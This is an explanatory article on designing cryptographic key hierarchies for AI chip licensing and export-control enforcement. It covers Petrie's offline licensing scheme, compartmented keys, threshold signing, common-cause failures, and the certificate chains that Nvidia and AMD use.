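# Key hierarchies that limit the damage from a compromised AI chip governance key

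## AI chip governance keys and what a thief could do with one

An AI chip governance key is a private cryptographic key. A chip, or a party checking the chip, accepts the key's signatures as authority over what the chip may run, how much it may compute or what it reports. Interest in such keys comes from proposals to enforce rules on advanced AI through hardware. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large models, are a convenient point of control because only a handful of companies can make them, while anyone can copy data or an algorithm. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts high-end data-center AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips.

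The United States restricts sales of these chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. A smuggled chip would be worth much less if it stopped working without regular permission from a regulator. But that permission would be a digital signature, and anyone who stole the private key used to make it could grant the same permission. The damage would depend on which chips the thief could affect, what the thief could make them do, and for how long. Together these make up the key's reach, which engineers also call its "blast radius".

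### Signatures, certificates and secure boot

In public-key cryptography, the owner of a pair of keys keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The owner uses the private key to compute a message's signature, a short string of data that depends on the whole message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature and message match. Altering the message breaks the match, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key. The check can't identify who used the private key, so a license signed by a thief who has the regulator's key is as valid as one signed by the regulator.

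A certificate is a signed statement about a public key, for instance that it belongs to a certain chip or that its owner may sign licenses. Certificates can form a chain. A chip might store only the public half of a root key, the key at the top of a hierarchy. The root key's owner rarely uses it, but signs a certificate with it for an intermediate key, which is used for everyday signing. When a message arrives, the chip checks the message's signature against the intermediate key, then checks the intermediate key's certificate against the stored root key. Web browsers verify the identity of websites in the same way.

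Organizations that sign important data usually keep the private key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that signs messages without releasing the key. An intruder who takes over the computers that send messages to the HSM cannot copy the key, but can have the HSM sign forged messages while the access lasts.

Chips have a simpler protection, the fuse, which is a bit that can be set once and never changed back. Fuses are therefore a good place to store keys, hashes of keys (short fingerprints that identify a key) and counters that must never go down. Secure boot often relies on fuses. When the chip powers on, it checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip before any customer's software starts, and refuses to run firmware that the chipmaker has not signed. Rollback protection adds a counter for the oldest firmware version the chip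 will accept, so that an owner cannot reinstall an old release with a known flaw.

An attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. The chip signs with a private key that no other chip has. Whoever requests the attestation usually sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip must include in its reply, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

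### The keys a governed chip depends on

A chip under the kind of control that these proposals describe would depend on four kinds of governance key.

| Key | Who holds it | What relies on it | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | The chipmaker | Every chip that boots only signed firmware, and every rule that the firmware enforces | Make altered firmware boot, for example with the license check removed |
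| License-signing key | A regulator, the chipmaker or a delegate | Every chip that needs a license to run | Write licenses for any chip that accepts the key |
| Device key | One chip and no other | Anyone checking that chip's attestations | Impersonate that chip |
| Provisioning authority's key | A signer at the factory | Anyone who must tell a genuine chip from an imitation | Certify fake chips as genuine |

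A license here is a signed message that lets a particular chip do a set amount of work. It is separate from the export license a seller needs before shipping the chip abroad.

The keys also differ in who might steal them. A firmware-signing or license-signing key is kept in a guarded building, so an outsider would have to break in or get help from a corrupt employee. A device key is inside a chip, and the chip's owner can spend months in a laboratory trying to extract it, but would get only that chip's key. The provisioning authority's key is more dangerous than any device key because it is used to certify all of them. In some designs, the chipmaker instead keeps a list of every chip's public key, and an attacker would target that list.

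### Petrie's 2024 design for offline licensing

The idea of an operating license for AI chips goes back to two reports, one by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND and the other, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS proposed a security module on each chip that would block it from operating without a periodically renewed license. Neither report described a particular design in much detail. Petrie (2024) did so in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, keeping the design as simple as possible so that chipmakers could deliver it as a firmware update, even to chips they had already sold. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

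The license is a small file, signed by the regulator, that specifies a number of clock cycles, the chip it is for and a license ID. Petrie chose clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work) because they track the time a chip spends in use and every AI chip can count them. The paper's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

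On starting up, and again whenever its allowance runs out, the chip looks in its memory for a license and makes four checks:

1. The device ID in the license matches the chip's own.
2. The license ID is larger than that of any license the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is reasonable. A negative number, for example, fails.
4. The signature fits the license under the regulator's public key.

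If no license passes, the chip sends an error message and does not compute. If one does, the chip records the license ID to prevent reuse, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. The meter counts down with the clock. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. The scheme is called "offline" because none of this needs a network connection. An owner with isolated machines could email a list of device IDs to the regulator and load the licenses by hand.

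The fourth check needs the regulator's public key, which Petrie puts in the firmware. If an owner substituted a different public key, the chipmaker's signature on the firmware would no longer be valid, and secure boot would reject the firmware. Storing the key this way avoids building new hardware to hold it, but makes the license check only as secure as the firmware-signing key. Anyone who has the firmware-signing key can sign firmware that contains a different public key or doesn't check licenses.

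Petrie notes that chip owners who obtained the regulator's private key could generate licenses that appear authentic, so the regulator must keep the key secure. To reduce this risk, Petrie suggests requiring signatures on each license from several regulators, or from some fraction of an approved group, such as two thirds. The firmware-signing key needs the same care. An attacker might steal it, or get an employee of the chipmaker to introduce a backdoor or modified firmware.

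Requiring several signatures makes the theft harder, because the thief must break into several organizations. But a thief who succeeds can still sign licenses for every chip, since every chip accepts the same group of signers. Petrie argues that the attacks that matter most are those that work cheaply on thousands of chips, and tolerates some physical attacks because an attacker would struggle to repeat them at that scale. By that standard this is a serious gap, because a thief can use a stolen license-signing key on each extra chip at almost no cost.

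Petrie later joined O'Gara, Kulp and several hardware-security researchers in writing up an August 2024 workshop on such mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues treat offline licensing as a future option, for use if the risks from AI warrant it or when dealing with less trusted actors. They put more weight on the unsolved problem of protecting chips against physical tampering by attackers as capable as states. Lawmakers have taken up chip location before chip licensing.

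### What exists today and what Congress has proposed

Leading AI chips already use signed firmware. Nvidia's product brief for its H100 chip, which Petrie quotes, lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. Attestation is also in use. CNAS reported in January 2024 that Google remotely verifies the chips in its data centers. It also reported that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia sell chips with many of the features that on-chip governance would need, but warned that companies do not usually design these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them.

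Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets a customer monitor chips across data centers. It was optional when it launched in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

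Mandatory operating licenses remain a proposal. The bill closest to passing, the Chip Security Act, concerns where chips are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, to reliably verify whether anyone has diverted them. Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or something purely physical, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. If it chose audits, the law might not depend on any governance key.

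The bill's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version on July 22, 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a slate of chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, citing Bloomberg on the timing, that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, and that leaders expected to release the defense package within days. As of early December 2026, the act was close to passage but not yet law.

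The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would bring license-signing keys into American law for the first time, though for online licensing rather than the offline form Petrie describes.

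*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), favors a centralized system that checks chip locations with pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Servers at known places, called landmarks, send a message to a chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second comes from at most 150 kilometers away. Real networks are slower and less direct, and CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The chip must also sign the reply with its device key, because otherwise any computer near the landmark could answer in its place.

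CSET recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be and for reporting when it is elsewhere, even after the chip changes hands several times. That role could go to the chip designers, trusted third parties, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. CSET wants a BIS-certified third party to run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The operator would probably sign its reports, and its signing key would then be a governance key too, because a thief could use it to report that a smuggled chip is in an approved data center.

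### One license-signing key for every chip

The simplest way to run a licensing system is to sign every license with one private key and put the matching public key in the firmware of every chip. This leaves the regulator with one secret to guard and the chipmaker with one version of the firmware to maintain. The basic form of Petrie's design works this way.

A thief who copies that key can forge licenses that pass all four checks. Three of the checks concern the license's contents, which the thief writes, and only the fourth depends on a secret, which the thief now has. Owners can read their chips' device IDs because they need them to apply for licenses, so a smuggler who wants forged licenses can send the thief a list. The thief then picks a license ID higher than any the chip has used and an allowance that looks normal. An ordinary laptop can compute thousands of signatures a second, so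 it could sign licenses for a million chips in a few minutes.

A thief could also use the key to disable chips. A license with an enormous ID would pass all four checks, and a chip that had recorded that ID would reject every genuine license with a smaller one. The thief would need a way to get the license onto the victim's machine. Firmware could limit how much the ID can increase at once, but Petrie's checks as written contain no such limit.

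The regulator might not find out for a long time. An offline chip reports nothing by itself, and forged licenses look the same as real ones. To guard against owners who hoard licenses, Petrie suggests that regulators demand attestations of license use before issuing more. But an owner with a supply of forgeries has no reason to apply for more.

The stolen key would keep working after the theft was discovered, because the matching public key is inside the firmware. To retire it, the chipmaker must sign a new release containing a new public key, and owners must install the release and raise the rollback counter. Smugglers would keep the old firmware, which accepts licenses signed with the stolen key, and nobody can force an update onto an offline chip in someone else's building. Law-abiding owners would install the update, but their chips would then reject every license signed with the old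 key. The regulator would have to either reissue all of those owners' licenses at once or let the new firmware accept both keys for a while, which would leave the thief's licenses working on the updated chips too.

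## Measuring how much damage one stolen key can do

The damage a stolen key can do depends on how many chips it affects, what powers it gives the thief, and how long its signatures keep working. In a book chapter on resilience, Google engineers similarly describe separating the company's systems by location, role and time. An intruder who breaks into one data center or steals one program's credentials should not be able to use that access everywhere or forever.

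A designer can reduce one of these quantities without changing the others. A key that works on 10,000 chips for three years gives a thief 30,000 chip-years of computing, more than the 25,000 from a key that works on 100,000 chips for three months. Stealing the second key could still do more damage, because training a large model quickly takes many chips at once.

In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to sign tokens, which an email service accepts as proof that a user has logged in. Microsoft meant the key for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the service checked tokens made it work on business and government accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a US government panel, found that the hackers could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but stopped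 replacing consumer keys that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. The key worked until June 24, 2023, eight days after the State Department reported suspicious activity.

The hackers entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, a small fraction of what they could have opened. Microsoft believes they were selective to avoid detection. Reach measures what a thief could do with a key, which may be far more than the thief does. It also depends on what the receiving system checks, because a label that limits a key to one region or one use has no effect if the chip doesn't check it.

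### Allowing forbidden use and switching chips off

A thief might want to run chips that the regulator has forbidden, or to stop other people's chips from running. Different keys give these two powers.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes moving the license check from firmware into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across each chip. Each block generates a nonce and accepts only a license made for that nonce. As in the 2024 design, a valid license adds to an allowance, but each block keeps its own allowance and halts its part of the chip when that allowance runs out.

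Someone who stole the license-signing key in this design could make unlimited licenses, but couldn't use them to switch chips off, because a license can only add to an allowance. In Petrie's 2024 design, a thief could disable a chip with an enormous license ID, but that attack would not work here because the blocks check nonces instead of IDs.

If an attacker instead destroyed every copy of the license-signing key, nobody could make new licenses, and every chip that needed them would stop once its allowance ran out. The chips would never work again, because Petrie puts the matching public key in the wiring of the circuit, where nobody can change it. For the same reason, a thief's copy of the private key would work for the life of the chips, unless the designers had built in a way to retire it. Petrie's defense against destruction is to keep encrypted backups in several places, which also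 gives a thief more places to look.

In a design like Petrie's 2024 one, where firmware enforces the licenses, someone who steals the firmware-signing key could sign firmware that skips the license check or firmware that refuses to compute. The first is easier to use because a smuggler will gladly install it. To disable someone else's chips, the thief must also get the firmware onto that person's machines.

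### One key compared with 400

We can compare arrangements of keys using a hypothetical fleet of 4,000,000 accelerators, assuming a 1% chance each year that someone steals any given key. Both numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. There is no good record of thefts from which to estimate the real risk.

If one license-signing key covers the whole fleet, the expected number of chips exposed each year is 1% of 4,000,000, or 40,000. If the regulator divides the fleet into 400 compartments of 10,000 chips, each with its own key, the expected number is still 40,000, because each of the 400 keys adds 1% of 10,000, or 100 chips.

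Dividing the fleet among 400 keys leaves the average loss unchanged, but it replaces a small chance of total loss with a near certainty of partial loss. With one key, there is a 1% chance each year of a theft that exposes the whole fleet. With 400 keys, if thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>400</sup>, or about 98%, and the regulator should expect about four. The chance of losing all 400 keys in one year is 0.01<sup>400</sup>, or 10<sup>−800</sup>, which is effectively zero.

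A stolen key is easier to replace when fewer devices use it. Google's engineers give the example of a company with web servers in several data centers. If each data center has its own certificate, staff can respond to a break-in by revoking the affected data center's certificate while the others keep working. If all the servers share one certificate, staff must quickly replace it everywhere, including on servers the intruder never touched. Likewise, if each key covered 10,000 chips, a chip regulator would have to replace a stolen key on only those chips instead of on all 4,000,000.

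The equal averages depend on the assumption that each key has a 1% risk however many keys there are. In practice, the risk per key might rise or fall as the number of keys grows. A regulator can probably guard one key better than 400, but attackers will spend more to get a key that controls the whole fleet. Google runs a separate copy of its job control system in each location partly because a single central one would be so valuable to an attacker.

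Dividing the fleet would help much more if the number of successful thefts depended on how many capable attackers there were, rather than on how many keys they could choose from. With a 1% chance each year of one theft anywhere in the system, using 400 keys would cut the expected exposure to 100 chips a year. The actual figure is probably between 100 and 40,000 chips a year, depending on whether each extra key gives attackers a new way in.

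### When one cause exposes every key

The chance of losing every key is close to zero only if the thefts are independent. But the regulator might keep all 400 keys in the same model of HSM, so one flaw in that model would expose them all. An administrator with access to every key could do the same damage, as could a break-in at the one building where the regulator keeps them.

Suppose a tenth of each key's 1% risk comes from a cause like this. Then there is a 0.1% chance each year of losing the whole fleet to that shared cause. Two fully independent keys would have only a 0.01% chance of both being stolen in the same year, so the shared cause is the main source of the risk of total loss as soon as there are two keys. Adding more keys, such as going from 400 to 4,000, would reduce the damage from an ordinary theft but not the 0.1% chance of losing the whole fleet.

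Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the calculation above is a simple version of their beta-factor model. The nuclear industry worked on the problem early, because a reactor's backup pumps are little use if one fault stops them all. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modeling such failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study.

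Shared causes also make it slightly less likely that anything goes wrong in a given year, because failures bunch together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps in an automated process, each with a 5% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.75% and the chance of both is 0.25%. With the correlation measured in the paper, the chance of at least one falls to 8.33% and the chance of both rises to 1.67%. In the example fleet, the shared cause lowers the yearly chance of at least one theft from about 98% to 97%, so a regulator who only counted the years with thefts would see almost no difference.

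Even a very unlikely shared failure can matter more than the strength of the cryptography. *Too good to be true* (2016) examines a test for maliciously chosen cryptographic parameters. Each repetition of the test should make a bad parameter less likely to pass, but a hidden hardware fault could spoil every repetition. The paper calculates that a fault rate of 10<sup>−13</sup> per month makes a bad parameter more than 2<sup>80</sup> times as likely to pass.

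In the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites and government services, separate keys were compromised together. DigiNotar ran its certificate authorities on eight servers in a high-security room. All eight belonged to one Windows domain, and a single username and password opened them all, according to the interim investigation quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. *Black Tulip*, the report of the final investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that the intruder had taken over all eight servers and issued at least 531 false certificates. The private keys were in an HSM on the same part of the network, and the captured servers could use it to sign.

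The intruder may have been unable to use one of DigiNotar's keys, which belonged to the authority that served retail payments. The HSM could use a key only after someone had activated it with a smartcard, and the card for that authority had reportedly been in a vault throughout the break-in. If the key was inactive, the intruder could not have signed with it, even from the server that managed it.

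A regulator could use a method from nuclear safety to find shared causes before an attacker does. Analysts at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, look for groups of components that might fail together because of similarities such as manufacturer, maintenance and environment. For governance keys, the similarities to check would include the HSM model, the software that requests signatures, the staff with access, the building and the backups. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that this kind of probabilistic reasoning carries over from accidents to deliberate attacks. An attacker is more dangerous than an accident in one respect, because an attacker who finds a shared flaw can deliberately use it on every key.

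Using HSMs from different companies helps, but it has the same tradeoff as dividing the fleet. Suppose the regulator puts half of the keys in one company's HSMs and half in another's, and each product has an independent 0.1% yearly chance of a disastrous flaw. The yearly chance of losing the whole fleet to such flaws falls from 0.1% to one in a million, but the chance of losing at least half of it rises to 0.2%.

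### Compartments and quorums

Compartments limit what a theft exposes, while a quorum, like the group of regulators that Petrie suggests should sign each license, makes theft harder. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) describes ways to divide a private key into shares held by different parties. Each party computes part of the signature with its own share, so no machine needs to hold the whole key. The chips still check one ordinary signature against one public key.

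Take a rule that needs two of three shares, each with an independent 1% yearly risk of theft. It fails if a thief gets exactly two shares or all three:

3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

That is about 34 times safer than a single key. The rule also lets the regulator keep signing if one share is lost or destroyed. But a thief who gets two shares reaches the whole fleet, as with a single key.

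| Arrangement, with independent thefts | Expected chips exposed per year | Yearly chance of exposing any chips | Yearly chance of exposing the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 40,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 400 keys | 40,000 | 98% | Almost zero |
| One key, two of three shares needed | 1,200 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 400 keys, two of three shares needed for each | 1,200 | 11% | Almost zero |

The quorum figures assume that the parties replace their shares every year, so that a thief can't combine a share stolen one year with one stolen later. Brandão and colleagues warn that without such renewal, a quorum can eventually become less secure than a single key, because there are more shares to steal and thefts accumulate. With a 1% yearly risk and no renewal, the chance that a thief has two of the three shares after ten years is about 2.6%, compared with 0.3% with yearly renewal. At that risk, the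 quorum would become less secure than a single key only after 69 years, which is longer than any chip will be in use, but at a 10% yearly risk it would take less than seven years.

The parties can renew their shares without changing the private key, so the public key stays the same and the chips need no update.

Quorums are also weaker when the same cause can compromise several shares. If a tenth of each share's risk came from a cause common to all three, the quorum's yearly chance of failure would rise from 0.03% to about 0.12%. Brandão and colleagues list an operating system, hardware design, location and password among the things shareholders might have in common. An attacker who found a weakness in one of these might take every share with little more effort than taking one.

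Counting the groups of signers that could fail together is therefore more useful than counting individual signers. *MIRROR* (2026) makes this rule precise. It proposes protecting messages between AI agents by sending them over several routes, which is safe as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the routes. With five routes split two, two and one among three providers, the scheme stays safe if an attacker takes over any one provider. If two of a chip regulator's three signers rent HSMs from the same cloud company, a single break-in there could be enough to forge licenses.

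### Why 10,000 chips matter

The expected number of exposed chips gives every chip equal weight, but a few smuggled chips are much less dangerous than a large cluster. Petrie's 2025 paper aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. The main adversary it considers is a well-funded non-state group, such as a secret billion-dollar project, trying to unlock chips in bulk. By this standard, a hundred smugglers with 400 chips each would matter less than one project with 10,000, even though the smugglers would have four times as many chips in total.

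In the example fleet, each compartment holds exactly 10,000 chips, so a single stolen key could be enough for such a project. With compartments of 1,000 chips, it would need ten keys. But the fleet would then have 4,000 keys, and at a 1% annual risk each, about 40 would be stolen every year. A project that could buy keys from several thieves, and then buy chips from the matching compartments, would have more than enough keys available. Smaller compartments would be much more effective against a project that already had its chips. If those chips came from ten compartments, the project would need ten particular keys, and the chance of all ten being stolen in a year is 10<sup>−20</sup> if the thefts are independent. The protection therefore depends on how the regulator assigns chips to compartments, for instance by customer or region, as well as on the number of compartments.

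Using both protections closes most of this gap. If each of the 4,000 keys needed two of three shares, thieves would get about one usable key a year, and the chance of getting ten or more would be below one in a million. The regulator would have to look after 12,000 shares, and that administrative work limits how far it can divide the fleet. These odds again assume that thefts are independent. A shared cause with a 0.1% yearly chance of exposing every key would be over a thousand times more likely than independent thefts to give the project its 10,000 chips.

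## Root keys, intermediate keys and the limits placed on each

A regulator with 400 license-signing keys needs a way to tell each chip which key to accept. The chipmaker could put the right public key in each chip's firmware, but would then have to release new firmware every time the regulator replaced a key. With a chain of certificates, each license arrives with a certificate that the regulator has signed with the root key, so the regulator can introduce a new license-signing key without changing anything on the chip.

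### From the root key to a license

In the example fleet of 4,000,000 accelerators, the regulator might keep the root key in an HSM that has no network connection and spends most of the year in a safe. Setting up a compartment and licensing a chip in it would take these steps:

1. At the licensing office, a second HSM, which stays online, creates a key pair and releases the public key.
2. Staff carry the public key to the root HSM and sign a certificate for it. The certificate gives the compartment number and permits the key to sign licenses.
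3. The online HSM signs licenses with the new private key, and the office sends out each license with the certificate attached.
4. A chip that receives the license checks the certificate's signature against the root public key it has stored.
5. The chip checks that the certificate covers its own compartment and permits license signing.
6. The chip checks the license's signature against the public key in the certificate, then checks the device ID, license ID and allowance as in Petrie's design.

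A chip that skipped the fourth step would accept a certificate written by anyone. A chip that skipped the fifth would accept licenses from any compartment's key, so one stolen key would again work on the whole fleet. Microsoft's email service had a similar flaw and accepted a consumer key for business accounts.

An attacker who steals the online key can license 10,000 chips. With the root key, the attacker can certify a new license-signing key for any compartment, and every chip would accept it.

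Recovery depends on whether a server or the chip does the checking. If a server checks chips' attestations, its operator can give it an updated list of revoked certificates without touching the chips. When a chip checks a license, notice of the revocation has to reach the chip, and a smuggler will block it.

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | Repair without touching the chips |
|---|---|---|
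| License-signing key for one compartment | License that compartment's chips | Partial. The regulator can certify a new key, but chips that never hear of the theft keep accepting the old one |
| A factory's certifying key | Certify fake chips as products of that factory | Yes. Verifiers reject the key, and the chipmaker certifies the genuine chips again |
| An intermediate key above several factories | Create new factory keys and certify fakes with them | Yes, but the chipmaker must replace every certificate below it |
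| A root key that servers use to check chips | Certify anything the servers check | Yes, once every server has a new copy of the root |
| A root key whose public half is in a chip's permanent memory | Certify anything the chip checks | No |

Revoking a factory's key also invalidates the certificate of every genuine chip that key certified. The chipmaker can certify the same device keys again with a new factory key, but it needs a list of genuine device keys recorded before the theft. The dates in the certificates can't show which ones were issued before the theft, because a thief can write any date.

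### Limits that a certificate can carry

Most certificates follow a format called X.509. The internet standard *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (RFC 5280; Cooper et al., 2008) defines the fields that limit what a certified key may do.

| Limit | Field in RFC 5280 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying other keys | `cA` in basic constraints, and `keyCertSign` in key usage | Unless both are set, verifiers reject any certificate the key signs |
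| Length of the chain | `pathLenConstraint` | Caps the number of further intermediates below this one |
| Names | Name constraints | Restricts whom or what the intermediates below may certify |
| Purpose | Extended key usage | Restricts the key to listed uses, such as signing code |
| Expiry | Validity | Sets the first and last dates on which the certificate is valid |

A license-signing key doesn't need to certify other keys, so the regulator should leave the `cA` flag off in the key's certificate. If the flag were on, a smuggler who stole the key could certify new keys and sell them to other smugglers.

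The path length is the maximum number of intermediate certificates that may follow in the chain, not counting the last certificate. Suppose a root certifies a product key, the product key certifies factory keys, and the factory keys certify chips. The product key's certificate needs a path length of one, because a factory certificate follows it, and each factory's certificate needs a path length of zero. A thief with a factory's key could then certify fake chips but could not certify another factory key.

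A name constraint applies only to names of the type it specifies, and under the standard a certificate with no name of that type passes. If a chipmaker limited a factory's key to one range of device names, a thief might get around the limit by issuing certificates without a device name. The verifier should therefore also reject any chip certificate that lacks one.

The standard lists a few purposes, including code signing, and lets any organization define more, so a regulator could add one for licenses. The standard has no field for a compartment number or a maximum allowance. The regulator would need custom fields for those and should mark them as critical, so that software that can't process them rejects the certificate.

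A server can check all of these limits, but a chip that is starting up can check only a few. The first code to run is in the boot ROM, a small memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes when it makes the chip. Nobody can repair a bug there, and code that reads X.509 certificates in full is long and complicated. A boot ROM is therefore safer with a short certificate in a fixed layout, and could realistically make these checks before running firmware:

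- The root public key in the certificate bundle matches a hash in the fuses.
- The root's signature on the intermediate's certificate is valid.
- The certificate has the right purpose code, and its product number matches the one in the fuses.
- No fuse marks this intermediate as revoked. A row of 16 fuses would let the chipmaker number its intermediates and retire up to 16 of them.
- The intermediate's signature on the firmware is valid, and the version is no lower than the rollback counter.

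Limiting the chain length doesn't require a field, because the ROM has code for only one intermediate key. Expiry dates are of little use at this stage, since a chip that has just powered on usually has no reliable clock. The ROM also can't ask a server about revocations. Once the ROM has verified the firmware, the firmware can check licenses more fully, and the chipmaker can fix bugs in the firmware with an update.

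### Nvidia's chain for switch trays and GPUs

Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* describes a four-level key hierarchy for the company's switch trays, the networking units that connect the GPUs in a server rack. An identity root certifies an intermediate key that Nvidia keeps at its headquarters. That key certifies intermediate keys for the manufacturing facilities, which certify the key in each device. The device key is stored in a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip, and signs the tray's attestations.

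Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists the certificates for one product line, the VR NVL switch tray. The root has one intermediate certificate below it for the product, which has four numbered intermediates below it. If someone stole the key to one of those four, customers could reject the certificates signed with it and still accept trays certified under the other three. The root key can stay in a better-protected place because the factories don't need it for each device.

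Each TPM also has a second key that its manufacturer, rather than Nvidia, has certified. Forgery would be harder if customers checked both keys, because a thief with a factory's key would also need either a genuine TPM for each fake tray or a key stolen from the TPM's manufacturer.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a similar chain of five certificates for Nvidia's GPUs: root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation. The provisioner's key certifies each GPU's device key, which certifies an attestation key that the GPU makes when it starts. The GPU supplies the last two certificates, and the driver, which is software on the host computer, supplies the other three. An owner who controlled the driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces the supplied root with its own copy before checking the signatures.

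The verifier then queries an Nvidia server to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains. Nvidia can therefore revoke an intermediate certificate on the server without changing the chips, and every verifier that checks will reject it. The server must also sign its responses, so its signing key becomes another governance key. A thief with that key could not certify a fake GPU, but could make a revoked certificate appear valid or a valid one appear revoked.

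Certificates stored inside a device are harder to replace. According to Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*, the ConnectX-9 network card carries its top three certificates in its software image, and the factory puts the fourth in write-protected memory. If Nvidia had to revoke the key that signed the fourth certificate, it could update the image but probably not the protected memory. It could still publish a replacement certificate for verifiers to download, because the card's own key would not have changed.

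### AMD's chain for server processors

AMD's chain has three levels and covers its EPYC server processors, which are CPUs rather than AI accelerators. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) gives most product families their own root key. The root key certifies a signing key for the family, which certifies a key for each chip. A thief who stole the root key for the Milan family could not certify fake chips from the next family, Genoa. But Siena, a later family, uses Genoa's root and signing keys, so the theft of either key would affect both families.

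AMD creates chip certificates on request instead of storing them. Its key server, which uses HSMs, issues each certificate for a particular chip running particular firmware versions. If someone stole Milan's family signing key, AMD could certify a new one with the Milan root and start issuing new certificates the same day. Customers who had saved old certificates would have to download new ones, but the processors would need no change. The root would be much harder to replace, because AMD binds the root's public key to each chip.

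AMD's certificates allow the root key to sign certificates and revocation lists but allow the family key to sign only certificates, so a thief with the family key could not forge a revocation list. Root and family certificates last 25 years. Chip certificates last seven, which is longer than most data centers keep a processor. Expiry would therefore do almost nothing to contain a theft, and AMD would have to rely on revocation.

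AMD's revocation list can't revoke an individual chip's certificate. Revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every chip's certificate the serial number zero, which also appears in an example published by the IETF, an internet standards body. The list can revoke the signing key for a whole chip family, but a customer who wanted to reject one compromised processor would have to keep a separate list of hardware IDs.

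### The Update Framework

Software updates raise the same problem as chip governance, because millions of machines accept whatever is signed with a few keys. In August 2008, an intruder broke into the server that signed packages for Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have had. Around the same time, an intruder at Red Hat, another Linux supplier, signed malicious versions of a remote-login program. Red Hat believed its hardware had protected the key from copying, but the company had no secure way to make customers' machines reject the malicious packages.

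In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) used these cases to argue for dividing authority among several keys. Their design, The Update Framework (TUF), has four roles. The root role lists the keys for all the roles. The targets role signs a list of the files that users may install, with a hash of each file. The snapshot role, originally called "release", signs a record of the latest version of every such list, so that an attacker can't mix old and new ones. The timestamp role frequently signs a short statement of which snapshot is current.

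The table shows what an attacker could do with each role's keys, assuming the attacker can also intercept users' requests for updates.

| Stolen keys | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates until another role's signed file expires |
| Snapshot | Nothing |
| Targets | Nothing |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide updates for a time and present mixtures of old and new files |
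| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install malicious software |
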